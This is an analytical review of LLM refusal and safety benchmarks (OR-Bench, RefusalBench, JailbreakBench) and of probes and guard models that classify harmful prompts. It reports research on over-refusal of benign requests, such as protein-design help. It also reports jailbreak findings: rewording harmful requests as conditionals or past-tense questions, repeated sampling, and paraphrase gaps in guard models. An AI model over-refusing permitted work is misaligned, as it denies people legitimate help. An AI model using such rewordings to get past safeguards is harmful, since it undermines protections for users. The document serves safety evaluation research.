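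Ordinary safe requests are not much use for measuring false refusals, because models refuse very few of them. Cui and colleagues therefore set out to produce many safe prompts that models were likely to refuse. They had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, generate 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm. After removing duplicates, they had the same model rewrite each prompt into five that should be harmless but still sound suspicious. They told it not to use fictional settings or reassuring words such as "legal" and "safe", but two of the example prompts they print still contain "legal" or "legally".

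Three LLM moderators (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. Those that a majority accepted went into the main set. The moderators sometimes wrongly flagged prompts because of particular words, so Mistral 7B answered each rejected prompt, and the prompt was added to the main set if the moderators found the answer safe. The labels of these prompts therefore depend on a response, and a harmful request could be labelled safe if Mistral 7B answered it vaguely or incompetently.

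OR-Bench has a main set of 80,000 prompts labelled safe, 600 harmful prompts to detect models that answer everything, and a hard set of about 1,000 safe prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues point out that, unlike AdvBench and XSTest, OR-Bench contains both commands and questions.

To check the safe labels, Cui and colleagues drew 100 prompts and collected five votes on each: three from annotators, one from one of the paper's authors, and one from the three-model moderator. They treated the majority vote as the true label. The moderator agreed with it on 93 prompts, and the human expert on 94. The moderator's own vote counted toward the majority, which can only have helped its score. The reported percentages imply that only 25 of the 100 prompts were harmful. The moderator labeled four of those safe, or 16%, and with so few cases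 the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 35%.

Cui and colleagues estimate the share of mislabeled prompts in the benchmark by assuming that 100 of 1,000 rewrites are harmful. The moderator accepts 16 of these and 96% of the 900 safe ones, so 16 of the 880 accepted prompts, or 1.8%, have the wrong label. Cui and colleagues say that the real share of harmful rewrites is below 10%, which would lower this percentage. At the upper end of the confidence interval, the percentage would be nearly 4%.

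An error of 1.8%, or about 1,450 of the 80,000 prompts, has little effect on the main set but could have a large effect on the hard one. The hard set contains prompts that several models refused, and models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts than safe ones, so this selection also concentrates the labelling errors. If one in five of the mislabelled prompts met the criterion, they would make up about 290 of the 1,000 hard prompts. The one in five is an assumption, and results from later models suggest that it is too high. GPT-4o refused 6.7% of the hard set and Llama 3.1 70B only 3%, which would be surprising if more than a quarter of the set were plainly harmful. Still, a refusal in the hard set is weaker evidence of a mistake than a refusal in XSTest.

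Selecting prompts by refusal also affects the measured refusal rates. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the main set and 99.8% of the hard set, and Cui and colleagues recommend the main set as the better guide to normal use. Models that helped to select the hard prompts are bound to look worse on them than later models, so the hard set probably exaggerates how much false refusals have declined. Llama 2 7B refused 13.8% of the safe AdvBench rewrites, 41.6% of the safe prompts that Noirot Ferrand and colleagues sampled from OR-Bench, and 87.4% of the hard set, although the judges were not the same throughout. None of these figures estimates how often it would refuse an ordinary user.

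Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89, so a ranking based only on harmful prompts would largely reflect a general tendency to refuse. A second set of harmful prompts wouldn't reveal this, because such sets tend to rank models similarly. Cui and colleagues compared the rankings of seven of the models on AdvBench and on their own harmful prompts, and found a correlation of 0.991.

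The same problem affects tests of safety measures. Cui and colleagues added a system prompt that told models to be both helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo then refused about 35% more harmful prompts but also about 55% more safe ones, whereas Mistral Large refused about 20% more harmful prompts and only about 10% more safe ones. If the test had included only harmful prompts, the system prompt would have seemed to work better on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

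### RefusalBench: matched prompts at three levels of risk

Newer models show the same pattern, at least in one specialised field. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models on requests for help with computational protein design. (The benchmark is unrelated to the one that Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues present in another paper called *RefusalBench*, which tests whether models decline to answer from flawed documents.) It has 47 groups of three prompts. The task is the same within each group, but the protein comes from a different tier of risk:

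- In the benign tier, it is a human protein with no biosecurity warning.
- In the borderline tier, it comes from a pathogen that requires a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority.
- In the dual-use tier, it is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls.

This extends the matched pair to three prompts. The match is not quite exact, because the one group the paper prints also varies some wording ("specify a protocol" in one prompt, "outline a methodology" in another). Both are commands, so the variation doesn't affect the sentence type.

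A separate control set contains 15 requests for openly harmful help with no medical or defensive purpose, which any well-aligned model should refuse. Each model received every prompt five times. On the 141 main prompts, overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The tables count direct and indirect refusals, but the methods section defines the main measure as direct refusals plus empty or off-topic responses.

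The control prompts amount to a small harmful-only benchmark. Seven models tied for first place on it by refusing all 75 attempts. The next table compares these seven on the other prompts.

| Model | Control prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.787 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 32.3% | 0.677 |
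| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 32.9% | 0.671 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 33.3% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 87.7% | 57.9% | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 76.6% | 0.234 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.038 |

Youden's J, in the last column, is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on safe ones. Weidener and colleagues treat the dual-use tier as harmful and the benign tier as safe. J is 0 for a model that refuses everything, answers everything or refuses at random. Unlike F1, J does not depend on the proportion of harmful to safe prompts, because each refusal rate is calculated within one label. Kimi K2.6 has the highest overall refusal rate of the 19 models, but its J of 0.038 is close to that of a model that refuses everything.

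A test with only harmful prompts can miss a change between releases, as it would have with Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but version 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign prompts. All three versions refused 100% of the dual-use and control prompts.

The results depend on the labels here too. The dual-use prompts, unlike the controls, have a legitimate research context, so it is not obvious that a model should refuse them. If the control prompts replace them as the harmful class, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's J rises from 0.132 to 0.922, which moves it from eighth to second, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 falls from second to fifth. Grok 4.20 ranks first either way. Gemini refused 96% of the control attempts but 17% of the dual-use ones, and most of its dual-use answers were partial, with caveats or omissions. The lower refusal rate could be appropriate or a failure,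 depending on what those answers contained, which Weidener and colleagues leave to a later study.

The benign label could also be disputed, because it depends only on the protein, while the four Claude models' refusal rates also varied by task. Together, the models refused 10.1% of benign requests about predicting a protein's structure and 83.6% of those about designing enzymes. A developer that restricts certain design tasks regardless of the protein would not consider all of the enzyme-design refusals false, but they still hinder researchers working with ordinary human proteins.

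The control set has only 15 prompts, each repeated five times. For a model that refused all 75 attempts, Weidener and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 95.1% to 100%, calculated as if the attempts were independent. If a model always responds to the same prompt in the same way, there are only 15 independent results, and the interval widens to about 80% to 100%.

Whenever the Claude models refused a control prompt, the response was a content-filter message from Anthropic's infrastructure, so the refusal rates may partly reflect a filter outside the models. The same models could behave differently without that filter. All the prompts also concern protein design, so Claude Opus 4.7's 76.6% refusal rate on the benign tier does not mean that it refuses a similar share of harmless requests in general.

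### Refusal rates in developers' own reports

Developers also publish refusal results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Weidener and colleagues argue that these evaluations, like academic ones, have mainly used refusal rates, overall or by subject area, without reporting how well a model separates risky from harmless requests. They do not support this with a survey of system cards. They also note that developers now compete on low false refusal rates, but that there is no shared set of scientific prompts for comparing developers' claims.

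An older case shows why the set of prompts matters. Anthropic reported fewer false refusals for Claude 3 than for its predecessors, but Cui and colleagues found that Claude 3 refused more safe prompts than most other companies' models. Both can be true, since on OR-Bench's hard set Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of prompts, Claude 3 Opus 91%, and GPT-4 Turbo 12.7%.

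## Classifiers trained on commands and tested on questions

Researchers also use these datasets to train classifiers, including probes, which read a model's internal activations, and guard models, separate models that screen text for harm. If the training prompts are all commands, a classifier may do worse on questions, and testing it only on commands won't reveal this.

### How a probe predicts refusal

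An LLM passes a prompt through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token (a word or part of a word). To locate the part of a model that determines refusal, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues kept only the first few layers and took the vector *h* of the last token, which can draw on everything before it. Their probe then computes

p = σ(a · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

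Training adjusts the weights *a* and the constant *b*. The probe's output *p* lies between 0 and 1. It predicts refusal when *p* exceeds a threshold that the researchers chose to maximise F1 on the training data.

Each prompt's label records whether the model refused it. If Llama 2 refuses a safe prompt, an accurate probe has to predict a refusal, so F1 measures how well the probe predicts the model's behaviour, not the prompt's safety. Using the first 20% of the layers, the probes for all four models reached an F1 above 0.8. This is less impressive for Llama 2 on OR-Bench, where the model refused 707 of 1,000 prompts, because a probe that always predicted refusal would have an F1 of 0.83. For Gemma 1, which refused just under half the prompts in each dataset, the same probe would have an F1 of about 0.65.

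### Why a split of one dataset is an easy test

These results come from five-fold cross-validation. The researchers divided a dataset into five parts, trained the probe on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. This does little to separate training prompts from test prompts in AdvBench, because the dataset contains near-duplicates. If a test prompt has one near-duplicate, a random split puts it in the training data 80% of the time. If the prompt has eight, the average that a count of 58 distinct behaviours would imply, at least one is almost certainly in the training data. Keeping near-duplicates in the same part would prevent this, but the test prompts would still have the same grammar and origin as the training prompts.

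Combining an all-harmful dataset with an all-safe one creates a further problem, because any feature that identifies the dataset, such as the layout of an email, also predicts the label. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much random splits of such combined data overstate accuracy. Fomin collected 18 datasets of harmful requests, other attacks and ordinary text, and merged two of them for testing. With random splits, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996, meaning that it scored a random malicious prompt above a random benign one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin instead held out each dataset in turn and trained the probe on the rest, the AUC fell to 0.912.

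Across four models, the AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 points. Some of this drop could come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may differ. But on the six datasets with an official test split, accuracy was also 1 to 25 points lower when Fomin held out the whole dataset. A gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that contain both labels, so single-label datasets aren't the only cause.

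Sentence type can't explain the whole gap. With each dataset held out of training in turn, the probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both seem to consist of commands. HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text may be part of the reason, because they contain little that sounds dangerous. Fomin could also identify a prompt's dataset from the same activations with 89% accuracy, so a shortcut was available. But removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap.

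### From AdvBench to OR-Bench

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues also trained probes on AdvBench's commands and tested them on OR-Bench, which mixes commands and questions. The probe for Gemma 1 needed about 20% of the layers to reach an F1 of 0.9 on AdvBench, and about 50% to reach it on OR-Bench. With all the layers, they saw no significant drop from changing the dataset. They suspect that the early-layer probes had fitted patterns in how the training set was constructed, such as the difference between instructions and questions.

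The explanation is plausible, but swapping datasets can't prove it, because the datasets differ in more than grammar. Different language models wrote the harmful prompts, the mix of subjects differs, and OR-Bench's safe prompts are meant to sound suspicious. OR-Bench is also harder. Even probes trained and tested on OR-Bench scored about 5% lower than probes trained and tested on AdvBench. Since the figures of 20% and 50% come from different test sets, some of the extra depth may reflect this difficulty. A more informative comparison would test two probes on OR-Bench, one trained on AdvBench and the other on OR-Bench.

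Another experiment in the same paper suggests that early-layer probes are fragile even when the sentence type stays the same. The researchers attacked the models by adding computer-generated strings to harmful prompts, then checked whether the prompts that misled a model also misled its probes. For Llama 2, more than 90% of them misled the probe only when it used over half the layers. The AdvBench prompts in this test were still commands, so questions can't have caused the problem.

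A simple first check is to compare how often a probe trained on AdvBench makes errors on OR-Bench's questions and on its commands. A higher error rate on the questions would make grammar a more likely explanation, although the questions might also concern different subjects from the commands.

### Changing only the grammar

Klerings and colleagues avoided most of these problems by having an LLM rewrite each JailbreakBench command in seven other grammatical forms.

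Their classifier is a centroid probe. For each layer *l*, they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a prompt and subtracted the mean of the training prompts, which gives hₗ. They then averaged these vectors over the harmful training prompts to get one centroid, Hₗ, and over the harmless ones to get another, Bₗ. The score of a new prompt is the difference between two cosine similarities, which measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

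sₗ = cos(hₗ, Hₗ) − cos(hₗ, Bₗ)

Finally, they averaged the scores over all layers and classified a prompt as harmful if the result was zero or higher.

Klerings and colleagues computed the centroids from 70% of the commands and tested the probe on the other 30% in all eight forms. Accuracy was around 70%, with no meaningful difference between commands and the other forms. They conclude that a model's internal representation of harmful intent remains stable when the grammar changes.

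This is much better evidence about grammar than the cross-dataset test, but 70% accuracy is modest when guessing would give 50%. A single split leaves 60 of the 200 prompts for testing, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±12 points. Repeating the split and using the same requests in every form make differences easier to detect, but small ones could still go unnoticed. Accuracy could also stay constant across forms even if one form produced more missed harmful prompts and fewer false alarms.

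Vocabulary might also explain the stability. The average over all tokens partly summarizes the words in a prompt, and most of the content words stay the same when a command is rewritten as a question. This effect is limited in JailbreakBench because its harmful and harmless prompts have matched subjects. A classifier based only on word counts would show how much of the 70% is not explained by vocabulary.

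### How both results can hold

Suppose that turning a command into a question adds roughly the same vector *d* to its activations at a given layer. The probe's score before the final σ then changes from a · h + b to

a · (h + d) + b = (a · h + b) + a · d

If *d* is at right angles to *a*, the extra term is zero and the probe works equally well on questions. Otherwise, it shifts every question towards the same verdict. Training on commands alone gives no information about a · d, even if some commands are harmful and others safe, as in both studies. The probe may therefore transfer well at one layer and badly at another.

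The same reasoning applies to the centroid probe. If the training set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the two centroids point in opposite directions and the score reduces to 2 cos(hₗ, Hₗ). Changing a prompt's grammar has little effect on its classification if the change shifts hₗ at right angles to Hₗ.

The difference for Gemma 1 appeared when the probe used only the early layers. Klerings and colleagues averaged over all layers, so errors in a few early ones may not have affected their result. They also averaged over all tokens, while Noirot Ferrand and colleagues used only the last. In an early layer, the last token's vector probably still depends heavily on that token, so a question mark could make a large difference. Running an early-layer, last-token probe on the matched prompts of Klerings and colleagues would test this.

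The probes also differ in that one predicts whether the model refuses and the other predicts whether the prompt is harmful. Klerings and colleagues took the centroid method from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), which provides some evidence that a model's refusals can diverge from its representation of harm. A classifier based on that representation flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that Llama 2 had accepted. It flagged only 59% for Llama 3 8B and 55% for Qwen2 7B, so the evidence that models recognise the harm in requests they answer is much weaker for those two. Where refusals and the representation of harm diverge, grammar could change the first without changing the second. A refusal probe would then have to take grammar into account to be accurate, while a harmfulness probe could ignore it.

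### Harmless prompts with harmful-looking structure

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes for malicious prompts mostly learn surface patterns. They trained probes on seven models, using the last token in the last layer. Accuracy exceeded 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same pair of datasets, one harmful and one harmless.

They then trained probes on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, together with one of two harmful datasets, and tested them on other datasets. The probes classified at most 43% of AdvBench and 31% of HarmBench as harmful. Those trained on the harmful dataset ForbiddenQuestions classified only 0.4% to 15% of AdvBench as harmful. A simple rule that questions are harmful and instructions are safe could explain why these probes missed most of AdvBench's commands, but not why they correctly classified 89% to 95%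 of Dolly as harmless, since Dolly also contains questions (Fomin quotes one about hardwood and softwood).

Fomin's probe scored 90.8% on AdvBench, while Wang and colleagues got at most 41.7% with the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. Fomin trained on many datasets instead of two, which suggests that more varied training data helps, at least on AdvBench. The improvement on HarmBench was smaller, from 29% to 42.8%.

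To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while preserving the grammar and length, as in "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o rephrase these harmless versions. The table shows accuracy for probes trained on Alpaca and the original harmful prompts. An accurate probe would classify both rewritten sets as harmless.

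| Model | Dataset | Original | Harmless, same structure | Harmless, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

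The probes thus flagged most of the harmless prompts that kept the original structure. This is strong evidence that they were not detecting harm alone, though some of the replacements were odd phrases, which may have caused some of the errors. The improvement after rephrasing doesn't show that commands as such caused the false alarms, because GPT-4o was told to keep the prompts instructional. The comparison also lacks rephrased harmful prompts, so a probe that classified every unfamiliar wording as harmless would do equally well in the last column. The poor results on unseen datasets make that a real possibility.

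Vocabulary also matters. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, which contain alarming words. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and short phrases, was usually more than 95% accurate when the training and test data came from the same datasets. A high score on such a test therefore requires very little understanding, though this doesn't prove that probes rely on word counts.

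The choice of layer did not fundamentally change the results. For Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on the first layer scored 97.9% within its own datasets and 23.3% on AdvBench, while a probe on the last layer scored 99.5% and 41.7%. Logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the harmless prompts with the original structure.

When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets. They infer that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this knowledge. However, the test again compared AdvBench and HarmBench with ordinary instructions, which word counts can largely separate. The models' answers on XSTest or the harmless rewrites would be better evidence.

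David and Fomin (*Prompted to Discriminate*, 2026) tried to improve probes by adding an instruction to classify the prompt and reading the activations after that instruction. This raised the average AUC on datasets held out of training by up to about 4 points. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so they do not claim that their probe detects actual harmfulness.

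A linguistics study shows that a grammatical control can greatly change the interpretation of a probe. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) tested whether a model represents the hint in "Larry caused the car to stop" that Larry did something unusual. "Larry stopped the car" has no such hint. Probes separated the two kinds of sentence with up to 100% accuracy, but they also reached 87.5% to 97.5% on controls such as "The chef wanted the butter to melt", which have a similar structure without the hint. The probes had largely detected the more complex sentence structure.

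### Guard models

Guard models read the text itself and usually train on far more examples than probes do. In Fomin's comparison, Meta's Llama Guard detected 97.4% of harmful requests, while the probe detected 64.7% at a similar false positive rate. On jailbreaks, which disguise the harmful request, Llama Guard detected only 28.9% and the probe 59.5%.

The evidence on paraphrases is mixed. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six guards from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families on rewordings that preserved the meaning. Rewording changed less than 1% of the guards' confident "safe" verdicts, but 36% to 75% of their confident "unsafe" verdicts. Several of these rates are round figures such as 50% and 75%, which suggests that few texts were confidently classified as unsafe.

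Newer guards seem more robust. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), English paraphrases changed verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than a placebo condition did. The only drop in detection of harmful instructions was 1.3 points, for one guard given terse wording. False positive rates varied more, with polite, verbose wording lowering one guard's rate by 4.8 points and raising another's by 3 points. These effects concern tone, length and vocabulary, so guards might still respond differently to commands and questions.

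Adding reworded prompts to a guard's training data can create a new bias if they all have the same label. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), a guard trained on indirect versions of harmful requests became better at detecting them but also began to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding indirect versions of harmless requests corrected this. However, the corrected guard flagged 9% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, up from 0.4% before any of this training, because the harmless training examples contained no such words.

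*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard whose developers tried to remove the vocabulary shortcut by pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic, using similar alarming words where possible. They claim that only intent then distinguishes the two. But they also specify that each harmless prompt should take the perspective of a defender or scholar and end by ruling out operational detail. If those features remain in the training prompts, the guard could learn to recognise them instead of the intent. The developers do not say they hold sentence type constant, so it could also differ within a pair.

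## The same requests in eight grammatical forms

The most direct way to test for sentence-type bias is to send a model the same requests in several grammatical forms and compare the refusals. Klerings and colleagues did this with commands and seven other forms. Their probe had classified the reworded prompts about as accurately as the original commands, but the models' answers varied far more across forms.

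### Eight versions of each prompt

The prompts come from *JailbreakBench* (2024), in which no harmful request repeats another, so the near-duplicates that make AdvBench results look too precise are less of a concern. *JailbreakBench* acknowledges that some of its 100 matching safe prompts are borderline and that AI companies might disagree about refusing them, so not every refusal of a safe prompt is clearly a mistake.

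Klerings and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite each command in seven other forms, with instructions to keep the meaning the same:

- four questions, of which three are in the active voice (present, past and future tense) and one is in the passive voice (present tense)
- a statement that makes the request indirectly
- a conditional that presents the request as hypothetical
- a nominalized version, which replaces the main verb with a noun, as in "the baking of bread"

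This makes 1,600 prompts. Llama sometimes refused to rewrite a harmful prompt, and after five failed attempts the researchers wrote the missing version themselves. They left out the subjunctive because the conditional already covers its hypothetical use, and indirect speech because it doesn't suit first-person requests. None of the eight forms is negated.

The three tenses are there because of an earlier result. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that harmful requests had a much higher ASR when reworded as past-tense questions. That rewording turns a command into a question and also changes the tense, so either change could have been responsible. Klerings and colleagues tested the changes separately and report that the ASR rises from commands to present-tense questions, and again from present-tense to past-tense questions.

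### Results for 16 models

The researchers tested two model sizes from each of eight families (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Olmo 3, Apertus, DeepSeek and Tulu 3). The models ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model generated ten responses to every harmful prompt, each up to 300 tokens long, and the WildGuard classifier scored them.

Conditionals had the highest ASR@10 in all 16 models. The increase over commands ranged from 15 percentage points for Tulu 3 70B to 71 points for Apertus 8B. In the Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek families, the larger model had the larger increase, so larger models were not reliably better. Some pairs differ in more than size. The two Llama models, for example, are from different releases (3.1 and 3.3).

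Two existing defences did not solve the problem. "Deep alignment" trains a model to return to refusing after it has started a harmful answer. It reduced the increase for Gemma 2 9B only from 25 points to 19. "Circuit breakers" are meant to disrupt a model's internal processing when it represents harmful content. In versions of Llama and Mistral with this defence, harmful commands reliably triggered the disruption, while the other forms mostly led to ordinary refusals. These models also refused more of the safe prompts.

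The command form does not by itself cause refusals. Klerings and colleagues gave three models 60 everyday requests, all phrased as commands, and none of the models refused more than 1%. The same models refused between 10% and 35% of JailbreakBench's safe commands, which resemble harmful ones. The researchers did not test the everyday requests in other grammatical forms, but the models refused so few of the commands that another form could hardly have lowered the rate.

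### The bias in one small model

The paper gives separate counts for every form for Gemma 2 2B, which is smaller than any of the 16 models. Each form has 100 harmful and 100 safe prompts, and the model answered each prompt once. The last column shows Youden's J, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on safe ones.

| Form | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused | Youden's J |
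|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 0 | 25 | 0.75 |
| Statement | 2 | 30 | 0.68 |
| Conditional | 24 | 8 | 0.68 |
| Nominalized | 21 | 13 | 0.66 |
| Question, present | 11 | 16 | 0.73 |
| Question, past | 17 | 17 | 0.66 |
| Question, future | 12 | 16 | 0.72 |
| Question, passive | 10 | 8 | 0.82 |
| All eight forms | 97 of 800 (12.1%) | 133 of 800 (16.6%) | 0.71 |

If the intended use were an equal mix of all eight forms, a benchmark that contained only commands would make Gemma 2 2B look both safer and more overcautious than it is. The benchmark would give an ASR of 0% when the true rate was 12.1%, and a false refusal rate of 25% when the true rate was 16.6%.

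The values of J vary less than the two error rates. The model answered 24 more harmful prompts when they were phrased as conditionals rather than commands, but also 17 more safe ones. Grammar seems to have changed how often this model answered overall more than how well it told harmful requests from safe ones. The margin of error for each J is close to ±0.1, so most of the differences in J could be due to chance.

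An equal mix of the eight forms is not neutral either, because half of them are questions. The next table applies other mixes to the same counts. In mixes that include questions, the four question forms have equal shares.

| Mix of prompts | ASR | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 0% | 25% |
| 50% commands, 40% questions, 10% conditionals | 7.4% | 19.0% |
| Commands, questions, statements and conditionals equally | 9.6% | 19.3% |
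| All eight forms equally | 12.1% | 16.6% |
| Conditionals only | 24% | 8% |

The result can look even better if the harmful and safe prompts have different grammar. With harmful commands and safe questions, Gemma 2 2B would have an ASR of 0% and a false refusal rate of 14%. Its J would be 0.86, higher than for any of the eight forms when used for both harmful and safe prompts. A tester who took harmful prompts from JailbreakBench and safe ones from XSTest could see a stronger version of this effect.

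With 100 prompts per form, the individual rates are fairly imprecise. Zero successes out of 100 is compatible with a true ASR of up to about 3.6%, and 24 successes with one between about 16% and 34%. The gap between commands and conditionals is clearly larger than chance would produce, but the data are not enough to establish whether conditionals succeed more often than nominalized prompts on this model (24 versus 21). The six-point difference between present-tense and past-tense questions is also uncertain.

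### How ten attempts enlarge the gap

Gemma 2 2B's ASR was 24 points higher for conditionals than for commands on a single answer, and 60 points higher on ASR@10. Sampling settings may explain some of the larger gap, because the single answers always used the most probable next token while the ten attempts were sampled randomly. But repetition alone can have a large effect. Under the ASR@10 formula, a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt becomes a 40% chance of at least one success in ten.

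If every command has a 0.5% chance of succeeding on each attempt and every conditional has a 5% chance, the gap is 4.5 points on one attempt and 35 points over ten. At higher rates, repetition shrinks the gap. Chances of 20% and 50% become 89% and 99.9% over ten attempts, so a difference of 30 points falls to about 11. A model with a small increase in ASR@10 may therefore refuse reliably in every form, or it may answer so many harmful commands that the rate can't rise much further. Readers need the ASR@10 for commands as well as the increase to tell these cases apart.

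The effect also depends on how the chance of success varies across prompts. An average chance of 5% gives an ASR@10 of 40% if all prompts are alike, but only 5% if five prompts in a hundred always succeed and the others never do. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that this variation matters by sampling 49 answers from two Llama 2 models to each of 100 harmful prompts at many sampling settings. The average success rate on one attempt stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success rose as the sampling became more random. Greater randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it slightly for others that had almost never succeeded, and with 49 attempts, many of those others succeeded at least once.

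Klerings and colleagues used each developer's recommended settings where these existed, which complicates the ranking of the 16 models. Apertus, with the largest increase, ran at a temperature of 0.8, and Tulu 3, with the smallest, ran at 0.6, where a higher temperature makes sampling more random. The settings may explain part of the difference between the two models, but they can't explain the difference between commands and conditionals within a model, since both were run with the same settings.

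Rewording a prompt repeatedly has much the same effect as sampling it repeatedly. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), an exploratory study of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, took prompts that the models had refused and made small changes meant to preserve their meaning. Across more than 3,200 runs, both models still refused over 94% of the time. Even so, about a third of the original prompts were at least partly answered in one or more versions, so someone who tries many versions of a prompt is more likely to get at least a partial answer than someone who tries only one.

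ASR@10 is a sensible measure for a persistent attacker, which is how Klerings and colleagues justify it. The single-attempt rate is more relevant for a user who asks once and accepts the answer. Ten attempts also give the judge ten chances to misclassify a harmless response as a success.

### What choosing the worst form does

The increases of 15 to 71 points compare commands with the worst of the other forms. A typical form produces a smaller increase. For Gemma 2 2B, the worst form had an ASR of 24% on single answers, while the seven rewritten forms averaged 13.9%. Including the commands lowers the average to the 12.1% in the table. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found a similar shift when comparing eight attacks on three models. Under one scoring method, the mean ASR was 68.3% for the attacks and 62.1% when the average included the unmodified prompts. The paper concludes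 that anyone reporting an average has to state which cases it includes, and this applies equally to grammatical forms.

Choosing the highest of several measurements also biases the result upward, because the highest one is likely to be high partly by chance. If seven forms all had a true ASR of 10% and a tester tried each on a different set of 100 prompts, the highest measured rate would average about 14%. Using the same prompts for every form usually reduces this bias. The bias probably matters little here, because conditionals were the worst form for all 16 models. A tester who had decided in advance to compare commands only with conditionals would have found the same increases.

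To measure the uncertainty, Klerings and colleagues used a paired bootstrap, which works as follows:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the original 100, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep the results for all eight versions of each prompt together.
2. Find the form with the highest ASR@10 in this new sample.
3. Subtract the ASR@10 for commands.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

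The resulting interval accounts for the somewhat different results, and perhaps different worst form, that another 100 similar prompts would have given. Keeping each prompt's versions together also accounts for the fact that a request that is easy to refuse in one form is often easy to refuse in the others. The researchers conclude that the increase is robust for all 16 models. A rough calculation supports this even for Tulu 3 70B, which had the smallest increase. If 15 of the 100 prompts succeeded only as conditionals and none succeeded only as commands, its 95% interval would be about 8 to 22 points. The interval would be wider if some prompts had succeeded only as commands.

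Selecting the worst form again in each bootstrap sample does not remove the selection bias, because the form selected in each sample ranks worst partly by chance. The bootstrap also does not convert ASR@10 into the risk from a single attempt. It can't detect a systematic mistake by the judge or the rewriting model, because such a mistake would affect all 10,000 samples. It covers only variation among prompts like those in JailbreakBench, which are all in English.

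The number of successes in the worst form may understate how many requests an attacker could get answered, because the attacker could choose a different form for each request. Some requests that fail as conditionals may succeed as past-tense questions. For Gemma 2 2B, between 24 and 97 harmful prompts succeeded in at least one form. The total is 24 if every prompt that succeeded in another form also succeeded as a conditional, and 97 if no prompt succeeded in more than one form. Narrowing this range would require the results for individual prompts.

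### Whether the rewrites ask for the same thing

The experiment measures the effect of grammar only if the eight versions request the same thing. The rewriting model was told to preserve the meaning, but the manual check covered only samples of each form, and it tested whether they were grammatical and matched the intended form. The researchers don't report a systematic check of meaning. They also understandably withhold the full list of reworded harmful prompts to limit misuse, but this makes it harder for others to check whether the meaning changed.

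Some changes in meaning are hard to avoid. A command can ask the model to write a particular text, such as a blog post. A question on the same subject may ask how people write such a text, and general advice would be a reasonable answer. A question in the past tense can ask about history, and a hypothetical one about consequences. If the new version asks for something less harmful, answering it is not necessarily a mistake, and the prompt may need a different label.

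Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed this problem when they tested OpenAI's o1 models. Many answers that their judges had counted as successes would have been less useful to an attacker, such as general information about writing an article instead of the article itself. Klerings and colleagues' harm check excludes plainly harmless answers, but it does not establish that an answer to the reworded prompt is as harmful as an answer to the command would have been.

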